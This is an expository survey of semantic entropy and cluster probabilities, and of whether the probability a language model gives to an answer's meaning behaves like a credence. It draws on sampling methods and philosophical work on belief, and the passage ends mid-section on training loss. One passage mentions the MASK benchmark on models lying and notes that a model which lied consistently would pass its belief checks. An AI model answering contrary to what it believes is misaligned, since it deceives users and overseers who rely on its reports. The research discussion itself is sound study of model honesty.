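# Whether the probability a language model gives to an answer's meaning behaves like a credence

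## How answers are grouped by meaning, and what a credence is

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each fragment that could come next. A model asked the same question ten times may give ten differently worded answers with only two or three meanings between them. Since 2023, researchers have grouped such answers by meaning and measured each group's share of the total, which is the cluster probability of that meaning. This share looks like a degree of confidence. If nine answers in ten name Paris as the capital of France, the model seems to be 90% sure of Paris. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. The cluster probability may be a credence, or it may only describe what the model tends to write. The evidence includes philosophical arguments, probability theory, and experiments on the models' outputs and internal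 states.

### Tokens, temperature and training

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $s$, made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and given a prompt $x$, is the product of its token probabilities:

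$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x)$$

Because the model draws tokens at random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Long answers also have low probabilities, even when they fit the question well, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35.

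The person running the model can sharpen or flatten the draws with a number called the temperature, $\tau$. The software divides every score $z_t$ by $\tau$ before it applies the softmax:

$$p_\tau(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are the ones the network computed. Lowering $\tau$ below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and close to 0 the model picks its most likely token nearly every time. Raising $\tau$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Many set-ups also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling.

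A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, by imitating examples, being rewarded for preferred answers, or both. This further training changes the token probabilities for purposes other than prediction, so findings about one kind of model need not hold for the other. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tested OPT, a family of base models, and put ten solved examples before each trivia question to get usable answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested instruction-tuned models such as LLaMA 2 Chat and GPT-4. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, however, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) use "base" for instruction-tuned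 models that they run at temperature 1 without adjustment.

### The semantic entropy procedure

Kuhn and colleagues devised the standard procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it. It is meant to flag questions on which a model's answers are unreliable. The first step is to sample a set of answers, usually ten. Farquhar and colleagues sampled theirs at temperature 1, and drew one more at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best answer, which they graded as right or wrong. Other studies use different settings. For example, Cherif (2026) drew five answers at temperature 0.7 in *HalluScan*.

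The next step groups the answers by meaning with a test called bidirectional entailment. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other when read with the question. The question is needed because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

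A second, usually smaller, language model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers. The sorting algorithm puts the first answer in its own cluster. It then compares each further answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other, and opens a new cluster if none match.

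The analyst now adds up the probability in each cluster. In principle the probability of a meaning $C$ is the sum over every possible way of expressing it:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with three answers to the question about France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the answers have three different meanings and grouping changes nothing. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the Paris cluster has probability 0.9.

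Nobody can list every sentence that means Paris, so researchers estimate the sum from the sample. The simpler estimator counts. With $M$ sampled answers, of which $|C_k|$ fall in cluster $C_k$,

$$\hat{P}_{\text{count}}(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{M}$$

This needs only the answers themselves, so it works for commercial models that hide their token probabilities. (The formula printed by Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, divides by the number of clusters instead, which cannot be right for a share.)

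The other estimator weights each answer by its likelihood. Raw likelihoods would penalise long answers, so the analyst first takes the average probability per token, in the sense of a geometric mean. In the explicit form that Lamb and colleagues give, with $|s|$ for the number of tokens in an answer,

$$\hat{P}_{\text{lik}}(C_k) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)^{1/|s|}}{\sum_{j} \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)^{1/|s|}}$$

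Length-normalised likelihoods are no longer probabilities, so the denominator renormalises them. For example, two different answers can each average 0.9 per token, which adds up to 1.8. Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses neither length normalisation nor renormalisation, so both steps are optional.

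Semantic entropy, finally, is the entropy of the cluster probabilities:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_k \hat{P}(C_k) \log \hat{P}(C_k)$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all answers share one meaning and grows as they spread across different meanings. Semantic confidence, a simpler related quantity, is the cluster probability of the most probable meaning.

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and it answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. Counting the answers gives cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a semantic confidence of 0.6 and a semantic entropy of about 0.90 nats. If the average token probability is 0.9 for each Canberra answer, 0.8 for each Sydney answer and 0.6 for the Melbourne answer, the likelihood estimator, which sums the likelihoods within each cluster, changes the cluster probabilities a little. Lamb and colleagues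 also test a variant that averages the likelihoods instead, and it changes the cluster probabilities a great deal.

| How the analyst adds up a cluster | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sum of length-normalised likelihoods | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Mean of length-normalised likelihoods | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.09 |

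The same ten answers can therefore give a confidence of 0.64 or 0.39. Lamb and colleagues compare seven such measures on the grounds that there is no unique way to define a distribution over meanings. Counting has one clear advantage for the question of credence, because as the sample grows, a meaning's share of the count converges on the chance that the model produces that meaning at the given settings. A share weighted by likelihood need not converge on that chance, because a probable answer both turns up more often and carries more weight each time. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer probability 0.6 and another 0.4. Ten typical draws contain six of the first and four of the second, so the weighted sums are 3.6 and 1.6, and the first answer's share is 0.69 instead of 0.6. The bias disappears if the analyst counts each distinct string once and does not normalise its likelihood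 for length, but then the sample has to contain nearly all the wordings.

The entropy formula has also changed. Kuhn and colleagues averaged $-\log P$ over the clusters with equal weight. For Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne this would give 1.34 nats, because the one Melbourne answer counts as much as the six Canberra answers. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, as in the formula above. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, use base-2 logarithms, so 0.90 nats becomes 1.30 bits.

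With either estimator, the cluster probabilities sum to 1 only because the analyst divides by the total over the meanings that turned up. Perth gets 0 in the example even if the model would have named it once in thirty tries. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that the count version underestimates the entropy at ordinary sample sizes because it misses such meanings. The paper adapts a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number it saw only once. One of the ten answers about Australia has a meaning that appears only once, so the formula puts the number of meanings at $3 \times 10 / (10 - 1)$, or about 3.3. The shares of the meanings that do appear are also subject to sampling error. If the true probability of Canberra is 0.6, the count share from ten draws has a standard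 error of about 0.15.

### The grouping is the analyst's choice

A model's output does not show which answers share a meaning, so the analyst decides by choosing an entailment model, a merging rule and, with the standard algorithm, an order of comparison. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that clustering assumes sameness of meaning is a yes-or-no relation that is symmetric and transitive. Entailment models do not guarantee transitivity. Suppose one matches answers that differ slightly in precision, so that "1998" matches "October 1998" and "October 1998" matches "1 October 1998", but "1998" does not match "1 October 1998". If "October 1998" comes first, the algorithm puts all three answers in one cluster and the semantic confidence is 1. If "1998" comes first, the full date ends up in its own cluster and the confidence is 0.67. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem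 and report that the groupings usually looked clear-cut on inspection.

Some later methods remove the dependence on order. *VISTA* (2026) compares every pair of answers and merges all those connected by a chain of matches. This makes the grouping transitive, so it would always put the three dates together. *HEDGE* (2025) offers a choice between entailment and a numerical measure of sentence similarity. For the similarity measure, it sets the threshold at the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The resulting cluster probabilities therefore contain information about correctness that the model did not supply, so they don't measure the model's own confidence alone.

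*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that mistakenly splitting one meaning into several groups lowers the confidence, and merging different meanings into one group raises it. If the entailment model separated four plain "Canberra" answers from two that added "in the Australian Capital Territory", the confidence would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. If it merged the Canberra answers with the Sydney answers, the confidence would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

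Such errors are fairly rare on short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand for each of two datasets and found DeBERTa right on 92.7% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on about 95% for CoQA, a reading-comprehension set. At temperature 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical strings of words, its accuracy fell to 61%. Entailment works less well on computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that, for more than 80% of Python and SQL prompts, an entailment model put all the answers in a single cluster, while grouping programs by what they do produced many more clusters. Even accurate entailment judgements can draw distinctions that a question doesn't require. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which their method separated a launch date from a bare year and rated the model as uncertain, though the difference probably did not matter to the person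 asking.

A looser rule for grouping answers doesn't reliably help either. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact string matching with entailment on two question sets so that paraphrases would merge, but every agreement-based score became 1.1 to 2.6 points worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

More samples do not always make up for poor grouping. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, prove this for an idealised case with three meanings, where a judge decides whether two answers mean the same thing and the analyst knows its error rates exactly. If the analyst could see the meanings directly, the expected squared error of the entropy estimate would shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ answers. With only the verdicts of a weak judge, whose chance of matching two answers depends on their meanings by an amount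 of order $\Delta$, the error shrinks as $(n^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$, which is much slower. For some judges, two distributions with different entropies look the same in every pattern of comparisons that links up to four answers, and no estimator can tell them apart unless $n^5\Delta^8$ also grows. The theorem covers judges far less informative than DeBERTa is on trivia, so it applies where the grouping is close to guesswork and does not provide an error bar for the ten-sample experiments.

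### The marks of a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person with a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital of Australia thinks it somewhat more likely than not. We can't directly observe beliefs in a program, but we can test whether a number behaves as a credence should. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* takes a similar approach and explains why a consistent actor must satisfy each of its metrics.

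A credence is about a proposition, something that can be true or false. The 0.6 in the Australian example could be the probability of "Canberra is the capital of Australia". It could also be the probability of "the next sampled answer will name Canberra", which is a claim about the program and could be true even if Sydney were the capital. A rule that justifies inferring a credence about Australia from output probabilities is called a bridge principle, and the case for treating the 0.6 as such a credence depends on finding a sound one.

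Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of cases that turn out correct. To test it, an investigator has to collect many questions on which the semantic confidence is, say, near 0.6 and check whether about 60% of the favoured answers are right. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a better score than a randomly drawn wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.51 for every right answer and 0.50 for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly miscalibrated. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC because calibration would require the total probability of every possible way of stating the correct answer, which they judged intractable to compute. Most work on semantic entropy also used AUROC,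 and Lamb and colleagues set out to test calibration.

Calibration is limited evidence of whether a number is a credence. Overconfident people have credences, so a miscalibrated number could still be one. An analyst can also calibrate almost any informative score by checking how often each value goes with a right answer, but that doesn't make the score a belief.

Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability across related propositions. The standard argument for coherence uses bets. Someone who is 0.6 sure of a claim and 0.6 sure of its negation should be willing to pay 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on each. Exactly one of the bets pays, so this person loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. The probabilities of the clusters for a single question are automatically coherent, because the analyst has divided them by their total so that they sum to 1. A more informative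 test asks the model separate questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital and whether it is not, and checks whether the resulting probabilities are coherent.

Lastly, a credence does not change when only the wording of the question or the sampling settings change. "Which city is Australia's capital?" means the same as "What is the capital of Australia?", and lowering the temperature gives no information about Australia. A credence should, however, respond to new evidence in the prompt, such as a passage from an atlas. Human beliefs also shift with the framing of a question, so small changes in a model's probability would not show much about whether it behaves like a credence. If the changes were large, it would be unclear which of the many probabilities was supposed to be the belief.

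### The rival reading

On the competing view, the cluster probability measures what the model tends to write. The 0.6 estimates how often the model, under this prompt and these settings, writes something that the chosen entailment model groups with "Canberra". This follows from how the number is computed, whether or not the model has beliefs. Reading the number as a credence adds a further claim, which needs further support.

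Researchers describe the method in terms of both behaviour and knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues call their measure "a kind of semantic consistency check for random seed variation", which describes how the model behaves when the seed, the number that fixes the random draws, changes. In the same paper, they also take the measure's success as a sign that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued. Kossen and colleagues offer calibrated uncertainty in the model as one explanation of why the method works. Kossen and Gal worked on both papers.

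A result from Li and colleagues gives the behavioural reading some support. They sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that for about 12% of the model's wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. They then fine-tuned models to word the same answer in more varied ways. Afterwards the models' wrong answers also varied more in meaning, and the semantic entropy on them rose. A change in writing habits would be enough to explain this. If the entropy instead measured the model's uncertainty, practice in paraphrasing would have made the model less sure of its errors, which would be odd. The evidence is not conclusive, because one of the two training methods also showed the models up to 10,000 examples built from reference answers, which could have changed what they had learned about the facts.

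On both readings, a model trained on many documents naming Canberra and fewer naming Sydney might write Canberra more often, and the resulting shares might even be well calibrated. The readings disagree about how to interpret the change when someone lowers the temperature and Canberra's share rises from 0.6. On the behavioural reading, the new share is correct because the model now writes Canberra more often. On the credence reading, at least one of the two shares is wrong, and defenders of this reading have to explain which temperature gives the model's actual degree of belief.

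## The philosophical case for and against reading cluster probability as credence

Reading Canberra's share of the sampled answers as a credence assumes that models have degrees of belief and that sampling measures them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine both assumptions and ask whether scientists who write about a model's confidence mean it literally. They conclude that scientists generally do, that models may well have credences, and that current methods could fail to measure those credences even if models have them.

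### What scientists mean by a model's confidence

Suppose a researcher writes that a model is 95% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Read literally, the sentence describes a state of the model and is true or false. Keeling and Street argue against two weaker readings. On the first, the sentence is shorthand for a claim about which token is likely to come next. This doesn't fit how researchers use such sentences, because they ascribe confidence in propositions about film directors as well as in propositions such as "this token follows that text". On the second, the 95% is a useful signal of how far a user should trust an answer, whatever goes on inside the model. Keeling and Street reject this reading because the researchers who develop the methods often say that they want honest models, which report their own confidence faithfully. Some of these researchers also warn that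 a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, a warning that makes little sense unless the model has a confidence of its own that the imitation could misreport.

This argument concerns what researchers assume, but they could be wrong, and not all of them assume it. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests how rationally models revise their views, but it measures only "expressed belief", which it gets by having a second model read the first one's reasoning and score it from 0 to 1. The paper does this because it considers internal belief an open research problem.

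### Whether models have credences

Decision theorists disagree about what a credence is. Behaviourists treat it as a formal construct that an analyst derives from an agent's choices, while mentalists treat it as a real mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to models must have the mentalist kind in mind, because they seldom cite choices as evidence and they expect credences to explain how the model works. For these ascriptions to be literally true, the same kind of mental state would have to be possible in both a brain and a computer.

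A model's own statement that it is 90% sure is poor evidence that it has credences, since training teaches models to reproduce the way people talk. Keeling and Street think it more promising to argue that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are enough for the task. Stronger evidence comes from probes, which are small programs trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. They do better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street still call the evidence inconclusive. They point out that a desire whose strength happened to correlate with truth would also allow such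 predictions, and that even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

Both authors later co-wrote a more permissive paper, *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). It argues that people may ascribe beliefs and desires to chatbots by default, much as they do to animals, unless something counts against it. Isolated failures don't settle the matter on this view. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, without direct access to the letters, so its mistake resembles a limit of perception. This view makes it easier to say that a model believes Canberra is the capital, but it doesn't show that the model believes it to degree 0.6, because it gives no rule for determining how strong a belief is.

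### Three bridge principles

The credence reading needs a bridge principle to get from token probabilities to propositions, and Keeling and Street test three on yes/no questions. Let $s_X$ be a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition $X$. The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of one token:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

Suppose a model, asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and spreads another 0.15 over "Sure", "Absolutely" and similar words. The simple principle makes its credence 0.55. Keeling and Street object that nothing justifies favouring "Yes" over other tokens that affirm the same thing. The additive principle therefore sums over the set $\mathcal{C}_{\text{Yes}}$ of all tokens that mean yes, which gives 0.70:

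$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

The trouble now is that models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens (Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so the affirmative and negative totals do not add up to 1. If the words for no have a total of 0.10, the model's credences in a claim and its negation would sum to 0.80. The normalised principle ignores everything except affirmations and denials:

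$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

Keeling and Street describe a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%. Counting only affirmations and denials gives a credence of 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88. They object that this leaves out words such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which neither affirm nor deny the claim but do express an attitude to it. If the meaning of "Yes" makes its probability relevant, the meaning of "probably" should do the same. Yet they see no obvious way to combine the two into one credence. The 12% is the chance that the word "probably" appears, while the word itself expresses a degree of confidence in the claim.

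An analyst could merge the scales by counting "Yes" as 1, "probably" as 0.75 and "No" as 0, and averaging. In the Canberra example, with 0.12 on "probably", the average over the relevant replies is about 0.86. But the 0.75 depends on what the analyst takes "probably" to mean, and the method treats a flat "Yes" as complete certainty, which it seldom expresses in ordinary speech. A principle that solved this problem would still have to handle rewording, since a model can give "Yes" different probabilities for two equivalent questions.

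### From yes/no questions to open ones

For a yes/no question, the additive principle gives the cluster probability, since $\mathcal{C}_{\text{Yes}}$ is a cluster of replies with the same meaning. Keeling and Street cite Kuhn and colleagues as the source of the principle. An open question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" differs in several ways.

In the open format, the model has no direct way to deny a proposition. If answers meaning Canberra have a probability of 0.6, the credence that the capital is not Canberra can only be the 0.4 that went to other cities. In the yes/no format, the analyst measures the probability of "No" separately. The open format also treats answers as mutually exclusive, which suits questions about capitals better than questions with several correct answers. And it yields credences only in propositions the model generates, although a model that never names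 Perth might still give "Yes" considerable probability when asked whether Perth is the capital.

The analyst also has to turn each answer into a proposition. Wagner and Abend (2025) describe this step in *Express Your Doubts* as a function that maps each string to the event it refers to. They note that a realistic answer may refer to many events at once, and ask what a string like "probably heads" should map to.

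Keeling and Street discuss counting repeated answers, which they call consistency-based estimation, separately from the bridge principles. But the objections to those principles also apply to counting, because the samples also include hedged and irrelevant replies.

### Hedges, refusals and the Minimal Assent Connection

Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia's capital consist of "Canberra" five times, "Probably Canberra" twice, "Sydney" once and "I don't know" twice. Under a strict reading of bidirectional entailment, the "Probably Canberra" answers form their own cluster, because "the capital is probably Canberra" does not entail that it is Canberra, but an analyst could reasonably treat them in other ways.

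| Treatment of the ten answers | Canberra's share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers and "I don't know" each form a cluster | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| Hedged answers join Canberra; "I don't know" forms a cluster | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hedged answers join Canberra; the analyst drops "I don't know" | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| The analyst drops both | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The 0.2 that goes to "I don't know" is the chance that the model declines to answer, not a credence in any answer. It may depend as much on training in when to decline as on what the model has learned about Australia. A model that replied "I don't know" all ten times would have a semantic confidence of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, the same scores as a model that named Canberra every time. Those scores correctly measure consistency but make no sense as degrees of belief about a capital.

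Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend leaving such replies out. Their proposal, the Minimal Assent Connection, starts from the prompt "Is it the case that $p$?". The assent probability $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that affirm $p$, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and the dissent probability $ds(p)$ is the total for all replies that deny it. The credence is

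$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

This has the same form as the normalised principle that Keeling and Street reject. Hofweber and colleagues suggest a practical approximation that uses only "yes" and "no", and they leave its accuracy to be tested by experiment.

Hofweber and colleagues exclude refusals because a reply that avoids the question need not reflect any belief about $p$. They also exclude hedges. A speaker should say "I am certain" only when their credence is high, so a mismatch between hedge and credence is a fault, and it would be harder to detect if hedges helped to define the credence. Hofweber and colleagues therefore analyse "I am quite sure that $p$" as the claim $p$ plus a comment on the speaker's state, and count only the claim as assent.

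This is a good reason to measure hedges and credences separately, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies are representative. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.30, "no" with probability 0.02 and "probably" with probability 0.68. The formula gives a credence of 0.94, even though the model's most common reply expresses doubt. If another model refuses 97% of the time, assents 2% of the time and dissents 1% of the time, the formula gives a credence of 0.67, which doesn't reflect that 97% of the replies were excluded.

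Wagner and Abend prefer to have the model state probabilities for the possible answers directly, which removes the need to interpret hedges. Keeling and Street object that a stated number is also sampled at random. A model might write 95% on one run and 80% on the next, so no single report can be the credence, and a collection of reports raises the same question as a collection of answers.

The Minimal Assent Connection covers only "revealed belief", as its authors acknowledge, and would fail for a model that answered contrary to what it believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure such lying. It first establishes what a model believes by checking that its answers to related questions agree, and it reports that larger models pass these checks more often. The check still relies on the model's replies, so a model that lied consistently would pass it.

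Hofweber and colleagues also take a high credence to mean that a belief is hard to give up in the face of new evidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the strength of a belief and its stability as separate quantities. A cluster probability comes from a single prompt, so it could measure only strength. Two models that both name Canberra as Australia's capital nine times in ten might react very differently to a passage claiming that the capital is Sydney.

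### Truth as the standard of belief

Hofweber and colleagues argue that not every language model has beliefs to measure. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A dictionary contains information about the world without believing any of it. They argue that belief differs from other representations because its standard of correctness is truth. Someone who is not the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it.

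Hofweber and colleagues think base models have no states held to a standard of truth. Base models are trained only to predict text, so their internal states are good or bad according to how well they help with that. A base model might build an accurate picture of the world because it helps predict text, but if a simpler, false picture predicted text better, the false picture would be the better one by this measure. They think further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, being true can become part of the states' purpose, which would make them beliefs. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting the model to the world through a camera, could have the same effect. They concede that raters reward what they think is true, which may not be close enough to rewarding truth.

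If they are right, the cluster probabilities that Kuhn and colleagues computed for the OPT base models were not credences, even if they matched the facts well. Those that Farquhar and colleagues computed for LLaMA 2 Chat could be credences, provided its tuning rewarded truthfulness.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply to a related argument, that a model which only predicts sequences cannot know anything. They object that the goal of training does not settle how a system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some areas as a by-product. A model could likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues already allow for that, since their claim concerns what the states are for. But if human beliefs can have truth as their standard even though evolution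 selected for something else, Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why a base model's states cannot.

### Criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal what a model believes. An experimenter can elicit a person's credences by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts under a rule that earns the person the most, on average, for honest reports. Nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter its internal states, so Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling such a state belief-like.

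Accuracy requires the state to be right about questions where the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because well-known facts are both true and widely believed, so a state that tracks common belief would also pass. In earlier work, the same two researchers tested probes that had seemed to detect truth and found that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence requires the state to obey logic and probability and to survive rephrasing, but a state that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence can also be coherent over many sentences. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output, which researchers can test by altering the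 state and checking whether the answers get worse.

Although the criteria concern internal states, they help to show what a cluster probability lacks. It can be accurate, it is computed the same way for every question, and its coherence across separate questions can be tested. But the model does not use it. The analyst adds up the cluster after the answers exist, and no step of the model's computation depends on the total. On the mentalist view, a credence helps to cause behaviour, so the cluster probability could be evidence of a credence but not the credence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief need no internal representation, and a philosopher who identified belief with a disposition to give certain answers could avoid this objection.

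Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used probes to test models against the four criteria. In large models they found strong accuracy, and shifting the activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects. These results favour the view that models have something like beliefs, but they do not establish that a model whose internal state is 60% of the way towards "true" will name Canberra in 60% of its answers.

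### The missing mechanism

Keeling and Street think an analyst can avoid the distortions of sampling by using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and excluding no tokens. They argue that even then, we have no account of how a model's credence would show up in the frequencies of its answers, and no reason to take those frequencies as evidence of its credence.

How often a person gives an answer need not match their credence in it. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is Australia's capital, if asked to name one city, will say "Canberra" every time, and their answers would suggest a credence of 1. Wagner and Abend make the same point with a biased coin. If heads comes up 60% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts heads is right 60% of the time, while one who predicts heads at random in 60% of cases is right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A system rewarded for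 correct answers should therefore put all its probability on the most likely one. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which works against this concentration. The resulting probabilities depend partly on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to which city is the capital.

The argument about truth is hard to combine with the Minimal Assent Connection. Hofweber and colleagues argue that rewards for truthfulness could turn a model's states into beliefs, but Wagner and Abend argue that rewards for good answers also push output probabilities away from degrees of confidence. Base models aren't trained with these rewards, but their probabilities reflect what people write. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, which matches their training text better than it matches the actual color of bananas.

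A language model's answers might also vary for a reason other than a single degree of belief. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) models a language model as a mixture of views, each of which has its own probability and settles every basic statement as true or false. If the model produced each answer by drawing one view and reporting it, Canberra would get a share of 0.6 when the views that favour it have a total probability of 0.6. If the views' probabilities stayed fixed, the shares would also be coherent across questions, because a weighted average of consistent true-or-false assignments always obeys the probability axioms. From the outside, the mixture would look the same as a credence of 0.6, though no view in it assigns a probability of 0.6 to any statement.

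*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that goes beyond repeated answers to one question. If a model acts as though it holds a belief, a single hidden number should be enough to predict its responses to many related questions with reasonable accuracy. The paper applies the test to kidney disease screening, forecasts of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players work out each other's hidden roles. A number that predicted both decisions and answers would be better evidence of a credence than answer frequencies alone, but the mechanism would still need explaining. For a tuned model, that means explaining why the shares of its answers stay in proportion to its confidence when always giving the favoured answer would earn more reward. For a base model, it means explaining why the proportions in which people write things should match how likely those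 things are to be true.

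## Why training on text could yield calibrated cluster probabilities

Training a base model to predict text penalises it for giving the wrong probabilities to possible continuations. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this penalty can also make cluster probabilities match the share of correct answers, even though the model isn't trained on meanings. This would supply part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. One step of the argument has a proof, and the others are conjectures with partial support.

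### Meaning classes and their calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues group answers with a collapsing function, $B$, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer string $z$ and returns one of $K$ classes, written $B_x(z)$. If $B$ groups by meaning, "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in the same class. The theory allows any $B$, even one that sorts answers by their first letter, so it doesn't depend on an account of what meaning is.

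Applying $B$ to every possible answer turns the model's probabilities for strings into probabilities for classes, called the pushforward distribution and written $\pi_x$. The cluster probability of class $k$, $\pi_x(k)$, is the total probability of all strings in that class, not just those in a sample. The fraction of answers sampled at temperature 1 that fall in class $k$ estimates it. Because $B$ puts each answer in exactly one class, the theory leaves out cases in which entailment judgements are not transitive.

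Let $k^*$ be the most probable class, so that $\pi_x(k^*)$ is the semantic confidence, and let $y$ be the reference answer. The model is $B$-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{B_x(y)=k^*\} - \pi_x(k^*) \;\big|\; \pi_x(k^*)\big] = 0$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the reference answer falls in the top class and 0 otherwise. So across questions where the model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its favoured answer should be right 70% of the time.

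The definition covers only the favoured answer, so if a model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, the definition constrains only the 0.6. Full calibration would also require second choices with a share of 0.3 to be right 30% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues consider that too strong to expect, since it isn't feasible even to estimate full calibration when there are many classes. Their theory therefore doesn't show that Sydney's 0.3 is calibrated, although semantic entropy uses every share.

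### Calibration and the training loss

During training, the model's loss on a text is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. This log loss, or cross-entropy loss, is small when that probability is high and very large when it is close to zero.

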